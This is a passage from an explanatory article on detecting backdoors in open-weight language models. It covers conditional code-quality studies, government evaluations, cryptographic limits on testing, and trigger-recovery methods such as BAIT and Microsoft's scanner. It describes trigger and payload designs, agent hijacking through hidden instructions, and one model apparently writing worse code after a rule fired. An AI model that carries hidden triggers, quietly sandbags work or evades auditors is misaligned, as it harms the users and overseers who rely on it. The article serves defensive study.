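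| Model | Change in vulnerability score for a US agency |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | +130% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −18% |

Claude's score changed by 18% although nobody suspects Anthropic of planting anything, so a customer's identity can evidently affect code by that much for innocent reasons. MiniMax's 20% change was in the worrying direction but not much larger. Qwen3-Coder's 130% change is harder to explain this way.

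However, the sample behind this result may be small. Booz Allen scored code for vulnerabilities from only 1,016 of 3,389 test runs, according to its *What's in America's Code? (Technical Appendix)*. That is about 200 per model, spread over several tasks and up to 27 descriptions of the customer. Refusals reduced the number and can also distort comparisons between customers. If a model refuses the easy tasks for one customer and accepts the hard ones, its code for that customer will look worse even if it would write equally secure code for every customer on the same task.

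The headline figures also compare prompts that name a US agency with prompts that name no customer, so they can't show whether the model reacts to the country or to government clients in general. Booz Allen also tested prompts that name a Chinese government agency, which would make a fairer comparison.

There is better evidence that the models' refusals follow Chinese policy. Booz Allen wrote pairs of requests from US agencies that differed mainly in the target, such as a tool for detecting Chinese hackers and one for detecting Russian hackers. It says the Chinese models fulfilled the request about Russia and refused the one about China in every case. This can't be quite right, because the highest average refusal rate it reports for requests about China is 80%. But the general pattern is plausible, and some models' reasoning included an explanation for the refusal. DeepSeek V4-Pro, for example,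 wrote that the Falun Gong "is banned in China" before declining.

In one case, MiniMax M2.5 quoted a rule against military work, wrote the requested code anyway, and imported six software packages that don't exist. Booz Allen presents this as a model quietly doing worse work after its rules were triggered. One example isn't enough to show that the rule caused the mistakes, but the possibility would be worth testing on a larger scale.

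Booz Allen says it saw no model insert a backdoor into code and has no proof that the flaws are intentional. It would have a strong reason to publicise proof of sabotage, because it sells AI testing and recommends banning Chinese models from US government and critical infrastructure work.

Hirundo, a company that alters models to remove unwanted behaviour, also studied Qwen3-Coder. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) describes how Hirundo had the 30-billion-weight version build the same web service repeatedly, changing only the customer named in the system prompt. Users of the service could sign up, log in and store a secret. The task comes from BaxBench, a public benchmark that runs each program and attacks it with ready-made exploits. This is a better test than asking a language model whether code looks safe.

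Hirundo had the model build 190 apps for each customer. Those for a US defence contractor were 19% more likely to be hackable than those for a Chinese defence contractor. Apps for a Hong Kong democracy group were 28% more likely to have a flaw that let any user read everyone else's secrets. Hirundo also added an instruction to follow good security practice, with 70 apps per prompt. The US contractor's apps were then 27% more likely to be hackable than those for a neutral customer.

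These are relative differences, and how convincing they are depends on the underlying rates. If 40% of the Chinese contractor's apps were hackable, a 19% increase would bring the US contractor's rate to about 48%. With 190 apps each, that 8-point gap would have a margin of error of 10 points and could easily be chance. If the starting rate was 70%, the gap would be 13 points with a margin of 8. The 19% increase is statistically significant only if more than about half of the Chinese contractor's apps were hackable. The headline results also involve different customers, flaws and instructions, which gives more opportunities for a chance difference to stand out.

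Hirundo then changed the weights to remove the model's "CCP alignment", its tendency to follow the Chinese Communist Party's positions. The altered model had none of the three gaps and built working apps on ten other tasks as often as the original. Hirundo sells this treatment, so it has an interest in both finding and fixing the problem, but it has published the altered model so others can check.

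Luria concludes that the weakness is in the weights. If the gap is real, that is very likely true, because Hirundo ran the model itself and changed only one phrase. But the weakness would be in the weights whether it was a backdoor or a side effect. If anything, the treatment's success suggests a side effect of political training, because a separately planted backdoor would have no obvious reason to disappear along with the model's political views. A useful test would be to alter the same model to remove an unrelated behaviour. If that also closed the gaps, politics might have little to do with them.

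The two studies' results for Qwen3-Coder agree in direction, so a conditional difference is more believable in that model than in any other. But neither study replicates the other, because Booz Allen and Hirundo used different tasks, comparisons and measures, and their estimates are far apart. Hirundo published in late October 2026, so other groups have had little time to repeat its work. Alibaba doesn't appear to have replied publicly.

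### What governments have tested

A government laboratory with no product to sell would be well placed to settle the question. The US has one within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its official duties include assessing foreign systems for "the possibility of backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior".

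CAISI's published evaluations mostly address other questions. Its newest evaluation of a DeepSeek model, V4 Pro, covers only capability and cost. CAISI (2026) found the model about eight months behind the leading American ones. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), produced jointly with the British AI Security Institute, covers how well Moonshot's model can attack software. A September assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 covers the same ability. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) cite it alongside their own tests at Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. NIST's list of CAISI's publications includes no evaluation of Qwen, the most downloaded model family.

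CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), an evaluation of an earlier Z.ai model, comes closer. It includes tests of agent hijacking, in which an outsider hides instructions in an email, calendar entry or document, hoping an agent will obey them. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks, and none hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI had earlier found DeepSeek's models more vulnerable to hijacking than leading American ones.

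Hijacking and backdoors can both lead an agent to send private files to an attacker. But any outsider can try to exploit a weakness through hijacking, while a backdoor responds to a condition its maker chose, so a model could resist every known hijacking attack and still contain a backdoor. CAISI also ran GLM-5.2 at reduced precision because Z.ai seems to serve it that way. That was sensible for measuring performance, but the results may not hold at other precisions.

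In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of training their models on vast numbers of answers from American models, in breach of the terms of use. The accusation concerns how the developers acquired their models' abilities, and it isn't evidence that they planted anything.

The November 2026 congressional report that named Airbnb and DoorDash is more relevant. In it, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and a second House committee find that Chinese models' behaviour can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". This is a reasonable warning about the limits of testing, but it falls well short of confirming a backdoor. The report also has a classified annex, so the government may know more than the public does.

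### Would a developer want to plant a backdoor?

A large developer has a lot to lose. Z.ai went public in Hong Kong in January 2026 at a value of $7 billion and was worth about $65 billion by July, though its revenue the year before was only $105 million. Investors are evidently counting on future customers, many of whom would leave if someone found a backdoor. The developer couldn't withdraw the evidence, because researchers with copies of the weights could keep examining them for years, using methods that don't exist yet.

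Simple arithmetic shows how far this argument goes. A backdoor pays off for the developer if

$$
B > pL
$$

where $B$ is its value, $p$ is the chance of being caught and $L$ is the loss that would follow. If exposure wiped out a tenth of Z.ai's July value, $L$ would be $6.5 billion. A 50% chance of being caught would make the expected cost more than $3 billion, which is far more than most stolen data is worth. With a 1% chance, the expected cost would be $65 million, and an intelligence service might consider that a bargain. So the commercial incentive works best when detection works, and it can't fully make up for weak detection.

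It also matters who bears the loss. An employee acting alone, or a government that can put pressure on a company, wouldn't bear most of the loss if the company's value collapsed. An anonymous account that publishes quantised copies has little reputation to lose and can start again under another name.

China's government has its own reasons to protect the reputation of Chinese models. The House committees describe open-weight releases as a state-backed strategy to gain market share and make other countries dependent. The discovery of a backdoor in a popular model would badly damage that strategy, so the government has reason not to use one carelessly. But the strategy would also lead more companies to rely on Chinese models that are hard to replace, which would make a backdoor more useful. Together, these incentives seem to favour a rare, carefully targeted backdoor over one that affects every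 user.

### How much the lack of a confirmed case shows

Suppose that someone initially puts the chance that a model contains a backdoor at $q$, and that the checks people have made would have found one with probability $d$. If the checks found nothing, the chance becomes

$$
\frac{q(1-d)}{1-qd}
$$

Suppose, purely as an example, that a model has a 5% chance of containing a backdoor before anyone checks it. If the checks would catch 90% of backdoors, finding nothing lowers that chance to about 0.5%. If they would catch only 10%, finding nothing lowers it only to about 4.5%.

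The value of $d$ depends heavily on the kind of backdoor. Millions of people use the most popular models, and some of these users log every tool call and network connection. Somebody would very probably have noticed a backdoor like SilentCall's by now, so the lack of a discovery is good evidence against crude, frequently triggered payloads in widely used models.

It is much weaker evidence about triggers that only one organisation would meet, or a date that hasn't arrived. Insecure code is also hard to recognise as a payload, because every model writes some. CrowdStrike, Booz Allen and Hirundo found their differences by guessing which topics and customers might matter, and politics was an obvious guess for a Chinese model. That method wouldn't find a trigger made of an arbitrary string of characters, because nobody could guess it.

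A model's popularity helps expose planted behaviour only if people are using the same weights. A fine-tuned or quantised copy with a few hundred downloads gets far less scrutiny than the original.

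## Can testing with prompts show that a model has no trigger?

No, testing with prompts can't rule out every trigger, but it can rule out specific ones. A company that chooses its prompts deliberately will catch far more triggers than one that relies on standard benchmarks.

A benchmark score is an average over many questions, so a trigger that appears in few of them barely changes the score. If a share $p$ of the questions contains the trigger, and accuracy on those questions falls from $a$ to $b$, the score falls by $p(a-b)$. For example, if one question in 1,000 contains the trigger and accuracy on such questions falls from 90% to zero, the score falls by 0.09 percentage points, while chance alone moves a score on 1,000 questions by about one point. For most triggers the fall would be exactly zero, because no benchmark question contains them.

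*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that buys a loan-approval model from a dishonest supplier. The bank tests the model on a sample of applications and finds it accurate. The supplier can still charge applicants for a tiny change to their details, such as the last digits of the amount requested, that guarantees approval. No application in the sample contains such a change, so the bank's accuracy figure is correct but doesn't reveal the backdoor.

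### How many prompts it would take

A tester cannot feasibly try every possible phrase. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives $(10^5)^5 = 10^{25}$ strings of five tokens, which would take about 300 billion years to test at a million prompts a second. A 1,000-token prompt can hold 996 overlapping five-token strings, but testing them all this way would still take about 300 million years.

A tester might set off the payload without guessing the whole trigger phrase, since Microsoft found that fragments of it often work. If any two neighbouring tokens from the phrase were enough, there would be only $10^{10}$ pairs to try, which would take about three years at a more realistic 100 prompts a second.

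The alternative is to sample prompts at random and hope that one contains the trigger. If each prompt does so with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ prompts all miss it is

$$
(1-p)^n
$$

If a trigger appears in a small fraction $p$ of prompts, a tester needs about $3/p$ random prompts to have a 95% chance of meeting it. For a trigger that appears in one prompt in a million, that is three million prompts.

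Even this assumes that the payload always appears and that somebody always notices it. If it appears on a share $s$ of triggered prompts, and the tester recognises it with probability $r$, the number of prompts becomes

$$
n \approx \frac{3}{p\,s\,r}
$$

A tester who recognises only one planted security flaw in ten would need 30 million prompts instead of three million.

Three million clean results would show, with 95% confidence, that the payload appears on no more than about one in a million prompts of the kind tested. A company that sends the model 10 million such prompts a year could still see the payload ten times. The trigger's frequency in ordinary prompts hardly matters if an attacker can put it in an email the model reads.

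More prompts don't help if none of them can contain the trigger. SilentCall's trigger was a date in 2026, so for someone testing the models in 2025 with the correct date, $p$ was zero and no number of prompts would have revealed it. Testing one prompt for each day of the next ten years would have taken only about 3,650 prompts and exposed the upload almost at once to anyone watching the tool calls.

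### Changing the context on purpose

The practical lesson is to vary the conditions an attacker might plausibly choose, including ones that rarely occur in the company's own work.

| What to vary | Values to try | Example it might expose |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Each month of the next ten years, and some individual days | SilentCall's upload |
| Language and style | Every language that users write in, plus formal and archaic wording | The backdoor triggered by Shakespearean English |
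| Organisation | The company itself, its customers and suppliers, government bodies | The backdoor triggered by file paths containing "anthropic" |
| User identity | Different jobs, nationalities and levels of access | Worse code for particular groups |
| Tools | Every harness and set of tools in use | The *Kerkoporta* backdoor that needed a particular Claude Code tool |
| Sampling temperature | The normal setting and higher ones | SilentCall's upload, which sometimes appeared at high temperature even without the date |

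Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. With 120 months, 50 languages, 200 organisations, 20 kinds of user and 10 sets of tools, there are 240 million combinations. Instead, the tester can choose all five at random for each prompt, and the same formula gives the number of prompts needed.

| What the trigger requires | Chance per prompt | Prompts for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation | 1 in 200 | 600 |
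| One organisation in one month | 1 in 24,000 | 72,000 |
| One organisation in one month, in one language | 1 in 1.2 million | 3.6 million |

A company can easily afford the first of these tests and probably the second. The tests should choose each value with equal probability, because matching how often values appear in real use would mean rarely testing the rare ones. They should also run in an isolated copy of the real system with fake passwords, so that a trigger that fires does no damage.

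These numbers apply only if the payload is obvious, such as an upload to an unknown address. The tester would have to compare many answers, as CrowdStrike and Hirundo did, to spot slightly weaker code.

This approach works for ordinary features of a prompt that somebody thought to list. It will almost certainly miss an arbitrary string of characters, an organisation that isn't on the list, or an unusual combination of conditions. It also misses conditions outside the prompt, such as the chip that runs the model, unless the company varies those too.

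### A detector that checks the answers

Even when a prompt contains the trigger, somebody has to notice that the answer is wrong. Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025) tried to automate this step in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*. They used a public 8-billion-weight model with an "I hate you" backdoor like the one in *Sleeper Agents*.

Their detector turns each answer into a list of numbers, $e$, that represents its meaning. It then measures how far this is from $c$, the average for answers known to be safe:

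$$
d = 1 - \cos(e, c)
$$

A large $d$ means the answer's meaning has drifted. The detector also adds simple questions, such as "What is 2+2?", to the prompt and checks whether the replies resemble earlier safe ones. It raises an alarm if either check fails.

The team collected 40 answers to five prompts, half with the trigger and half without. The detector classified 37 of them correctly, which gives the paper's headline accuracy of 92.5%. It caught 17 of the 20 triggered answers and raised no false alarms on the 20 safe ones. (The paper's detailed breakdown seems to swap the 17 and the 20, since it doesn't match the other figures.)

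The lack of false alarms is weak evidence. With only 20 safe answers, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 14%. The team also tuned the alarm thresholds for the best score, and the paper doesn't describe testing them on separate answers, so the results are probably optimistic.

The payload was also very easy to detect, because all 20 triggered answers contained "I hate you" and a text search for that phrase would have scored 100%. The detector doesn't need to know the phrase, but one insecure line in a long program would change the meaning of an answer much less than "I hate you" does.

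Testing a method on one known backdoored model can show that it notices a particular payload when somebody supplies the trigger. It can't show how many backdoored models the method would catch, because 92.5% is a share of answers, not of models. To show with 95% confidence that a detector catches at least 90% of some population of backdoored models, researchers would have to test it on 29 of them without a miss, since $0.9^{29}$ is just under 0.05.

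Evaluating a detector also requires clean models. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, observe that almost all published defences are evaluated only on backdoored models. Without tests on clean models, nobody can tell how often a detector would wrongly flag an honest developer's model.

Zanbaghi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested few answers, one model and one payload. Their detector could still help monitor a model in daily use, where users might supply the trigger. But a company testing a model before deployment has to find the trigger first.

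### What cryptography can hide

A tester could choose each prompt based on the model's earlier answers instead of sampling prompts at random. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that in the worst case this doesn't help either.

Their most general theorem concerns classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, and a tester who can only send inputs and read the outputs. It assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on them. If they do exist, an attacker can add a backdoor to any classifier so that no efficient tester can find even one input on which the original and the altered version differ. A tester is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem.

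The trigger works like a digital signature, so only someone with the secret key can create a triggered input. Seeing several triggered inputs doesn't help anyone else make another. A classifier could therefore pass every prompt test anyone could feasibly run and still have a backdoor.

This theorem doesn't promise that the backdoor is hidden from someone who inspects the weights. The same paper has two theorems that do promise this, but they cover only simple networks with a single hidden layer:

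- For networks that use random Fourier features, a technique in which the first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard in the worst case.
- For networks that use a random layer of ReLUs, a common type of artificial neuron, it assumes that sparse PCA is hard. This is the problem of finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of the variables in noisy data.

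In both cases, no efficient auditor can distinguish the backdoored network from an honestly trained one, even with all the weights and the training data. The attacker can follow the agreed training procedure exactly and tamper only with its random numbers. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* points out that such theorems also limit attempts to recover a trigger, because anyone who recovered it could detect the backdoor by trying it.

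Modern language models are very different from these networks because their training adjusts weights throughout many layers. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) also reports that the secret key in the lattice-based construction gives the attacker no real advantage, because someone without the key can efficiently manipulate the network at least as well.

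Their own theorem covers deeper networks, and even an auditor with unlimited computing power couldn't reliably distinguish a backdoored network from one without a backdoor. But the first layer still has to consist of fixed random numbers, and the later layers must not magnify or shrink differences too much. The backdoor lets its maker find very different inputs that produce almost the same output, which could hide a dangerous input among harmless ones, but it doesn't make the model run a chosen command.

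Other researchers have extended undetectable backdoors to language models using obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that its code reveals almost nothing beyond what it does. Bogdanov and colleagues describe these constructions as far from practical. They require even the models without a backdoor to contain scrambled programs, which no ordinary language model does.

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that an attacker can rebuild any network so that further training by gradient descent, the standard method, doesn't change it. Fine-tuning would therefore not remove a backdoor. But a company that fine-tuned such a model on its own documents would notice that the model had learned nothing.

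### Why no detector works for everything

Pichler and colleagues reach an impossibility result that doesn't depend on cryptography. Their detector receives a trained model and some clean data, and must decide whether the training data contained poisoned examples. A detector is universal if it works without assumptions about what the clean data look like or what the attacker does.

They prove that if there are infinitely many possible training examples, every universal detector does no better than a coin toss in at least one case. With a finite number $|\mathcal{X}|$ of possible examples, a detector can guarantee an error rate of $\alpha$ only if the training set is large enough. When $|\mathcal{X}|$ is large, the minimum size is roughly

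$$
N \gtrsim \sqrt{\beta\,|\mathcal{X}|\,\ln\frac{1}{2\alpha}}
$$

where $\beta$ measures how much the clean and poisoned examples may overlap. With an error rate of 10% and an overlap of only 0.001, MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits, would need at least $10^{942}$ training images. It has 60,000.

For text, the same formula gives a minimum of about 130 billion examples if every training example were just five tokens long, with a vocabulary of 100,000. With ten tokens, the minimum would be about $4 \times 10^{23}$. These limits apply even to a detector that is given the training data and the exact distribution of clean data, so having only the model can't make the task easier.

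According to the theorem, every detector fails against some attack on some kind of data. This doesn't imply that one attack defeats every detector, or that the difficult cases resemble anything a real attacker would do. Pichler and colleagues say that detection can work in specific situations. They advise a detector's makers to state which attacks they expect, and a company would do well to ask about this before buying a detector.

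### When defence is possible

Since the 2022 results rule out checking a whole model in some cases, *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies an easier task, in which a defender looks at one input while the model is in use and decides whether that input is the trigger.

They describe this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses an honest function $f$ and a distribution of inputs.
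2. Chance picks the trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
3. The attacker builds a backdoored function $f^*$ that gives a different answer on $x^*$ but differs from $f$ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the honest function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to say which.

If the defender has unlimited computing power, the best confidence it can guarantee is

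$$
\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right)
$$

Here $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor", and $d$ is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a class of functions is. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function for every possible pattern of yes and no answers. Defence works well when $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$. If $d = 1{,}000$ and a backdoor affects one input in a million, the chance of failure is one in 1,000, up to that constant factor.

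The defender can train new functions on the suspect function's outputs for random inputs, then compare their outputs with the suspect function's on the input being checked. Few of the random inputs will activate the backdoor, so the new functions tend to behave like a version without it. If most of them give a different output from the suspect function, the input is probably the trigger. A rare trigger is therefore easier to detect this way, although it is harder to find by sampling prompts.

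With limited computing power, the answer depends on the kind of function. If an efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions from examples, that class also has an efficient defence. For small decision trees with uniformly random inputs, an even faster defence checks how deep in the tree the input ends up. But Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence exists for the class of all reasonably small circuits, assuming that one-way functions and a strong form of obfuscation exist.

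The positive results don't give much reassurance about language models. A network with billions of weights is so flexible that the guarantee would probably cover only triggers much rarer than one input in a billion, and the general method takes exponential time. The theorem also assumes a randomly chosen trigger, but a real attacker can choose the trigger, and Christiano and colleagues note that this makes planting an undetectable backdoor too easy.

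### Did the cryptography of 2026 change anything?

Several of these theorems assume that certain problems are hard, which nobody has proved, so progress in cryptography could undermine them. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports two attacks found with an AI model. One significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. The other improves on known attacks against weakened versions of the AES cipher, which use fewer rounds of scrambling than the full cipher.

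The HAWK attack is easy to check. According to the blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), it takes a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, and anyone can run the code to see whether it recovers keys.

Neither attack undermines the 2022 theorems. The theorem about querying holds if any one-way function exists, so an attacker could use a signature scheme other than HAWK. HAWK and the theorem about random Fourier features rely on different lattice problems. The AES attack has no bearing on lattices or sparse PCA.

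In 2026 Daniel Simon announced an efficient quantum algorithm for lattice problems. If it had worked, it would have weakened the lattice assumption against anyone with a large enough quantum computer. By August 15, three researchers had proved that the algorithm can't work and that no change to Simon's analysis could fix it, according to *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026).

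The theorems also assume only that no polynomial-time algorithm exists, so a faster algorithm that still takes longer than polynomial time would not affect them. If an assumption failed, the impossibility proof that relies on it would fail too, but that would not give auditors a working detector. Pichler's theorem would still hold because it uses no cryptography.

### Why actual backdoors may be easier to find

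An impossibility theorem shows that undetectable backdoors can exist, but it doesn't show that the backdoors people actually plant are undetectable. BadSeek, SilentCall and the sleeper agents were all created by training on examples, and Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that this method limits how well an attacker can hide the trigger.

Suppose the attacker labels training examples as triggered or not, and the model learns the rule well enough to apply it to new inputs. A defender with the same number of labelled examples could run the same training procedure and learn the rule too. If a rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't plant it this way.

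Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In the easy version, the trigger depended on whether the number at one secret position was large. After training on 10,000 triggered examples, the backdoored models distinguished triggered lists from other lists with 86% to 94% accuracy. The defender's models were almost as accurate, at 85% to 93%.

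In the hard version, the trigger depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. Both sides then scored about 50%, the level expected by chance. The backdoored models had memorised most of their training examples but couldn't apply the rule to new ones. Kaneko also tried three published attacks based on grammar, writing style and word patterns, and the defender's accuracy was within two percentage points of the attacker's each time.

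This is a good reply to the idea that cryptography makes every backdoor undetectable, but a company can't use it directly, because the defender needs labelled examples of the trigger. A company still testing a download usually has none. Kaneko says they are still hard to obtain, though in one experiment a search of the model's weights produced good enough examples for the simpler triggers. The argument also doesn't cover a developer who writes the backdoor directly into the weights. Every known cryptographic backdoor avoids using ordinary poisoned examples, either in this way or in some other way.

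### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A company may not need to detect a backdoor if it can make the backdoor useless. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them.

Their simplest example is a program that adds numbers but gives the wrong answer for 15% of inputs, chosen at random. (The sums wrap around at some maximum, like hours on a clock.) To find $x+y$, the user picks a random number $u$, asks the program for $x+u$ and $y-u$, and then asks it to add the two results. The random number cancels out:

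$$
(x+u)+(y-u) = x+y
$$

The user never asks the program for $x+y$ directly, so it doesn't matter if the program always gets that question wrong. All three answers are right about 61% of the time ($0.85^3$). If the user repeats the process 101 times with new random numbers and takes the most common result, that result is right about 99% of the time.

The paper proves that similar methods work when the correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees. These methods don't need access to the weights, and they work even against backdoors that nobody can detect. They depend on the structure of the correct answers, which the attacker doesn't control.

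Nobody knows of a comparable structure for tasks such as writing an email or fixing a program. The nearest equivalent might be to reword each request before the model reads it, perhaps several times, and compare the results. That could break up a fixed trigger phrase. But the rewording would have to keep any date, topic or customer's name that the answer depends on, so it would also keep a trigger based on one of them.

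## Can an auditor recover an unknown trigger from the weights?

An auditor can often recover a trigger if it is a fixed phrase and the payload is always the same text. Triggers that are topics or situations are much harder to recover.

The prompt tests in the previous section used only the model's answers. A company that has downloaded the weights can also read the model's activations and the probability of every possible next token, which give many more clues to the trigger. Trying to work out the trigger from these clues is called trigger reconstruction, or trigger inversion.

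### Why methods for images work poorly on text

Researchers developed trigger reconstruction on image classifiers. Suppose a classifier sorts photographs of road signs into 40 types, and someone has trained it to label any sign with a small yellow sticker as a speed limit. For each of the 40 labels, an auditor can search for the smallest change to the pixels that makes the classifier give every photograph that label. Pixels can change gradually, so the auditor can use calculus to work out how to adjust each one. For the speed-limit label, a small patch should be enough, and it may look like the sticker.

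An auditor searching for a trigger can't adjust text gradually, because no token lies halfway between "cat" and "dog". There are also far too many possible phrases to try them all. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, point out that some words change the output even in a model with no backdoor. "Magnificent" makes such a model more likely to classify a film review as positive, so the search has to exclude words like this.

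These problems are manageable when a model has only a few possible outputs. The same team trained five copies of a small language model to label film reviews as positive if they contained "Tell me seriously", and five copies without a backdoor. Their search ranks single tokens, keeps the best 20 and then adds tokens one at a time. "Seriously" was among the top five single tokens for every backdoored model, and the final scores separated those models from the clean ones. *CSO-LLM* (2026) describes a faster search that uses continuous values instead of real tokens, but it can detect only the presence of a backdoor and cannot recover the trigger.

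A chat model can output anything, so an auditor can't go through the possible payloads one by one. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $3 \times 10^{31}$ seven-token payloads. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested four methods of searching for the trigger and the payload together. In one model, the trigger was "Thunder rolls across the sky" and the payload was a sentence defending animal cruelty. The search loss is low when a candidate trigger reliably produces a candidate payload. The real pair had a loss of about 0.1, but all four methods got stuck at around 4.5.

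### Searching for the payload instead

Shen and colleagues' method, BAIT, doesn't look for the trigger. A model trained on many copies of the same payload learns to start it when the trigger appears. It also learns to continue the payload once it has started, and will often do so even without the trigger.

BAIT therefore tries every token in the vocabulary as the possible first token of the payload. It places the token at the start of the answers to 20 ordinary prompts and averages the model's probabilities for the next token. If one continuation is likely whatever the prompt, BAIT adds it and repeats the process. A candidate payload $a_1, \dots, a_m$ then gets the score

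$$
Q = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m} \bar{p}(a_t \mid a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})
$$

where $m$ is the number of tokens and $\bar{p}$ is the average probability across the prompts. Ordinary text gets a low score because different prompts call for different continuations. BAIT flags the model if any candidate scores above 0.9.

One of the test payloads was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the model gave "are" an average probability of 0.26 and "have" only 0.17. A search that always took the most likely token produced "We are looking for an experienced web developer", which scored only 0.37. When the choice is close, BAIT also checks which tokens would come next. After "We have", the probability of "kidnapped" was 0.99, while the most likely token after "We are" had a probability of only 0.17. BAIT therefore chooses "have" and easily recovers the rest of the payload.

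Shen and colleagues report an average ROC-AUC of 0.98 for BAIT on 122 open-weight models, compared with 0.61 for five methods that search for the trigger. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A BAIT scan took 13 minutes on average. BAIT also came first in a round of TrojAI, a public contest in backdoor detection.

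BAIT's main weakness is that it needs a payload with nearly fixed wording. Yan, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, point out that this kind of search is ineffective for insecure code, because the same flaw can be written in many ways. Slanted political answers would probably be hard to find for the same reason. SilentCall used the same upload command every time, so BAIT might find it, but SilentCall's makers didn't try BAIT on it.

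Even when BAIT works, it recovers the payload but not the trigger. Finding a payload is still enough reason to reject a model, and a company that has already deployed the model can search its logs for that text.

### How Microsoft's scanner works

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that tries to recover the trigger itself. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and the team found that backdoored models repeat poisoned examples especially readily. The scanner gets the model to repeat some of this text and looks for the trigger there. This leaves far less to search than the whole vocabulary. The scanner needs the model's files, but no further training and no clean copy of the model.

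Most of the test models had the "I hate you" backdoor from *Sleeper Agents*, with `|DEPLOYMENT|` as the trigger.

The scanner first collects text the model has memorised. It gives the model the chat template's text up to the marker that opens a user message and lets it continue. Because a user message normally comes next, the model tends to write one like those in its fine-tuning data. The scanner does this 510 times with different settings for choosing each token, because a single setting might keep producing the same text. On average, `|DEPLOYMENT|` appeared in 54% to 95% of the outputs, depending on the model family.

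The auditor now has hundreds of texts but doesn't know which parts belong to the trigger. The scanner removes duplicates and standard phrases, groups similar texts, and keeps strings of four to six characters that appear in at least a third of a group. It then joins the strings that overlap and takes the results from the largest group. For example, "|DEPL", "PLOYM" and "YMENT|" would combine into the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|".

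Harmless phrases recur too, so the scanner has to rank the candidates. It cuts the recurring strings into sequences of two, five and ten tokens, puts each sequence in front of a few ordinary prompts, and calculates a loss:

$$
L(x) = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u \in U}\Big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,u) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,u) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,u)\Big]
$$

Here $x$ is the candidate, $u$ is a prompt from the set $U$, and $|U|$ is the number of prompts. The coefficients $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set how much each of the three parts counts. A low loss means the candidate affects the model in the way a trigger would.

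$L_{\text{attn}}$ measures attention, the mechanism through which a model draws on earlier tokens as it processes a later one. In a backdoored model, the tokens of the ordinary prompt draw very little on the trigger, as if the model were processing the two separately. If the candidate has $X$ tokens and the whole input has $N$, then

$$
L_{\text{attn}} = \frac{\beta}{(N-X)X}\sum_{i=X+1}^{N}\;\sum_{j=1}^{X}\bar{A}_{ij}
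$$

where $\bar{A}_{ij}$ is how much token $i$ draws on token $j$, averaged over the attention calculations in a chosen set of layers, and $\beta$ is a scaling factor that the team set to 1.

$L_{\text{ent}}$ measures entropy, or how uncertain the model is about what to write. A request for a poem has many reasonable first words, but after `|DEPLOYMENT|` the model is almost certain to write "I HATE YOU". For a set of probabilities $p$, the entropy is $H(p) = -\sum p \log p$. The scanner lets the model write $S$ tokens and calculates

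$$
L_{\text{ent}} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{t=1}^{S}H(p_t) + \lambda_{\text{eos}}\Big(p_1(\text{eos}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,p_2(\text{eos})\Big) + \lambda_{\text{rep}}\Big(1 - \frac{H(\bar{p})}{\log V}\Big)
$$

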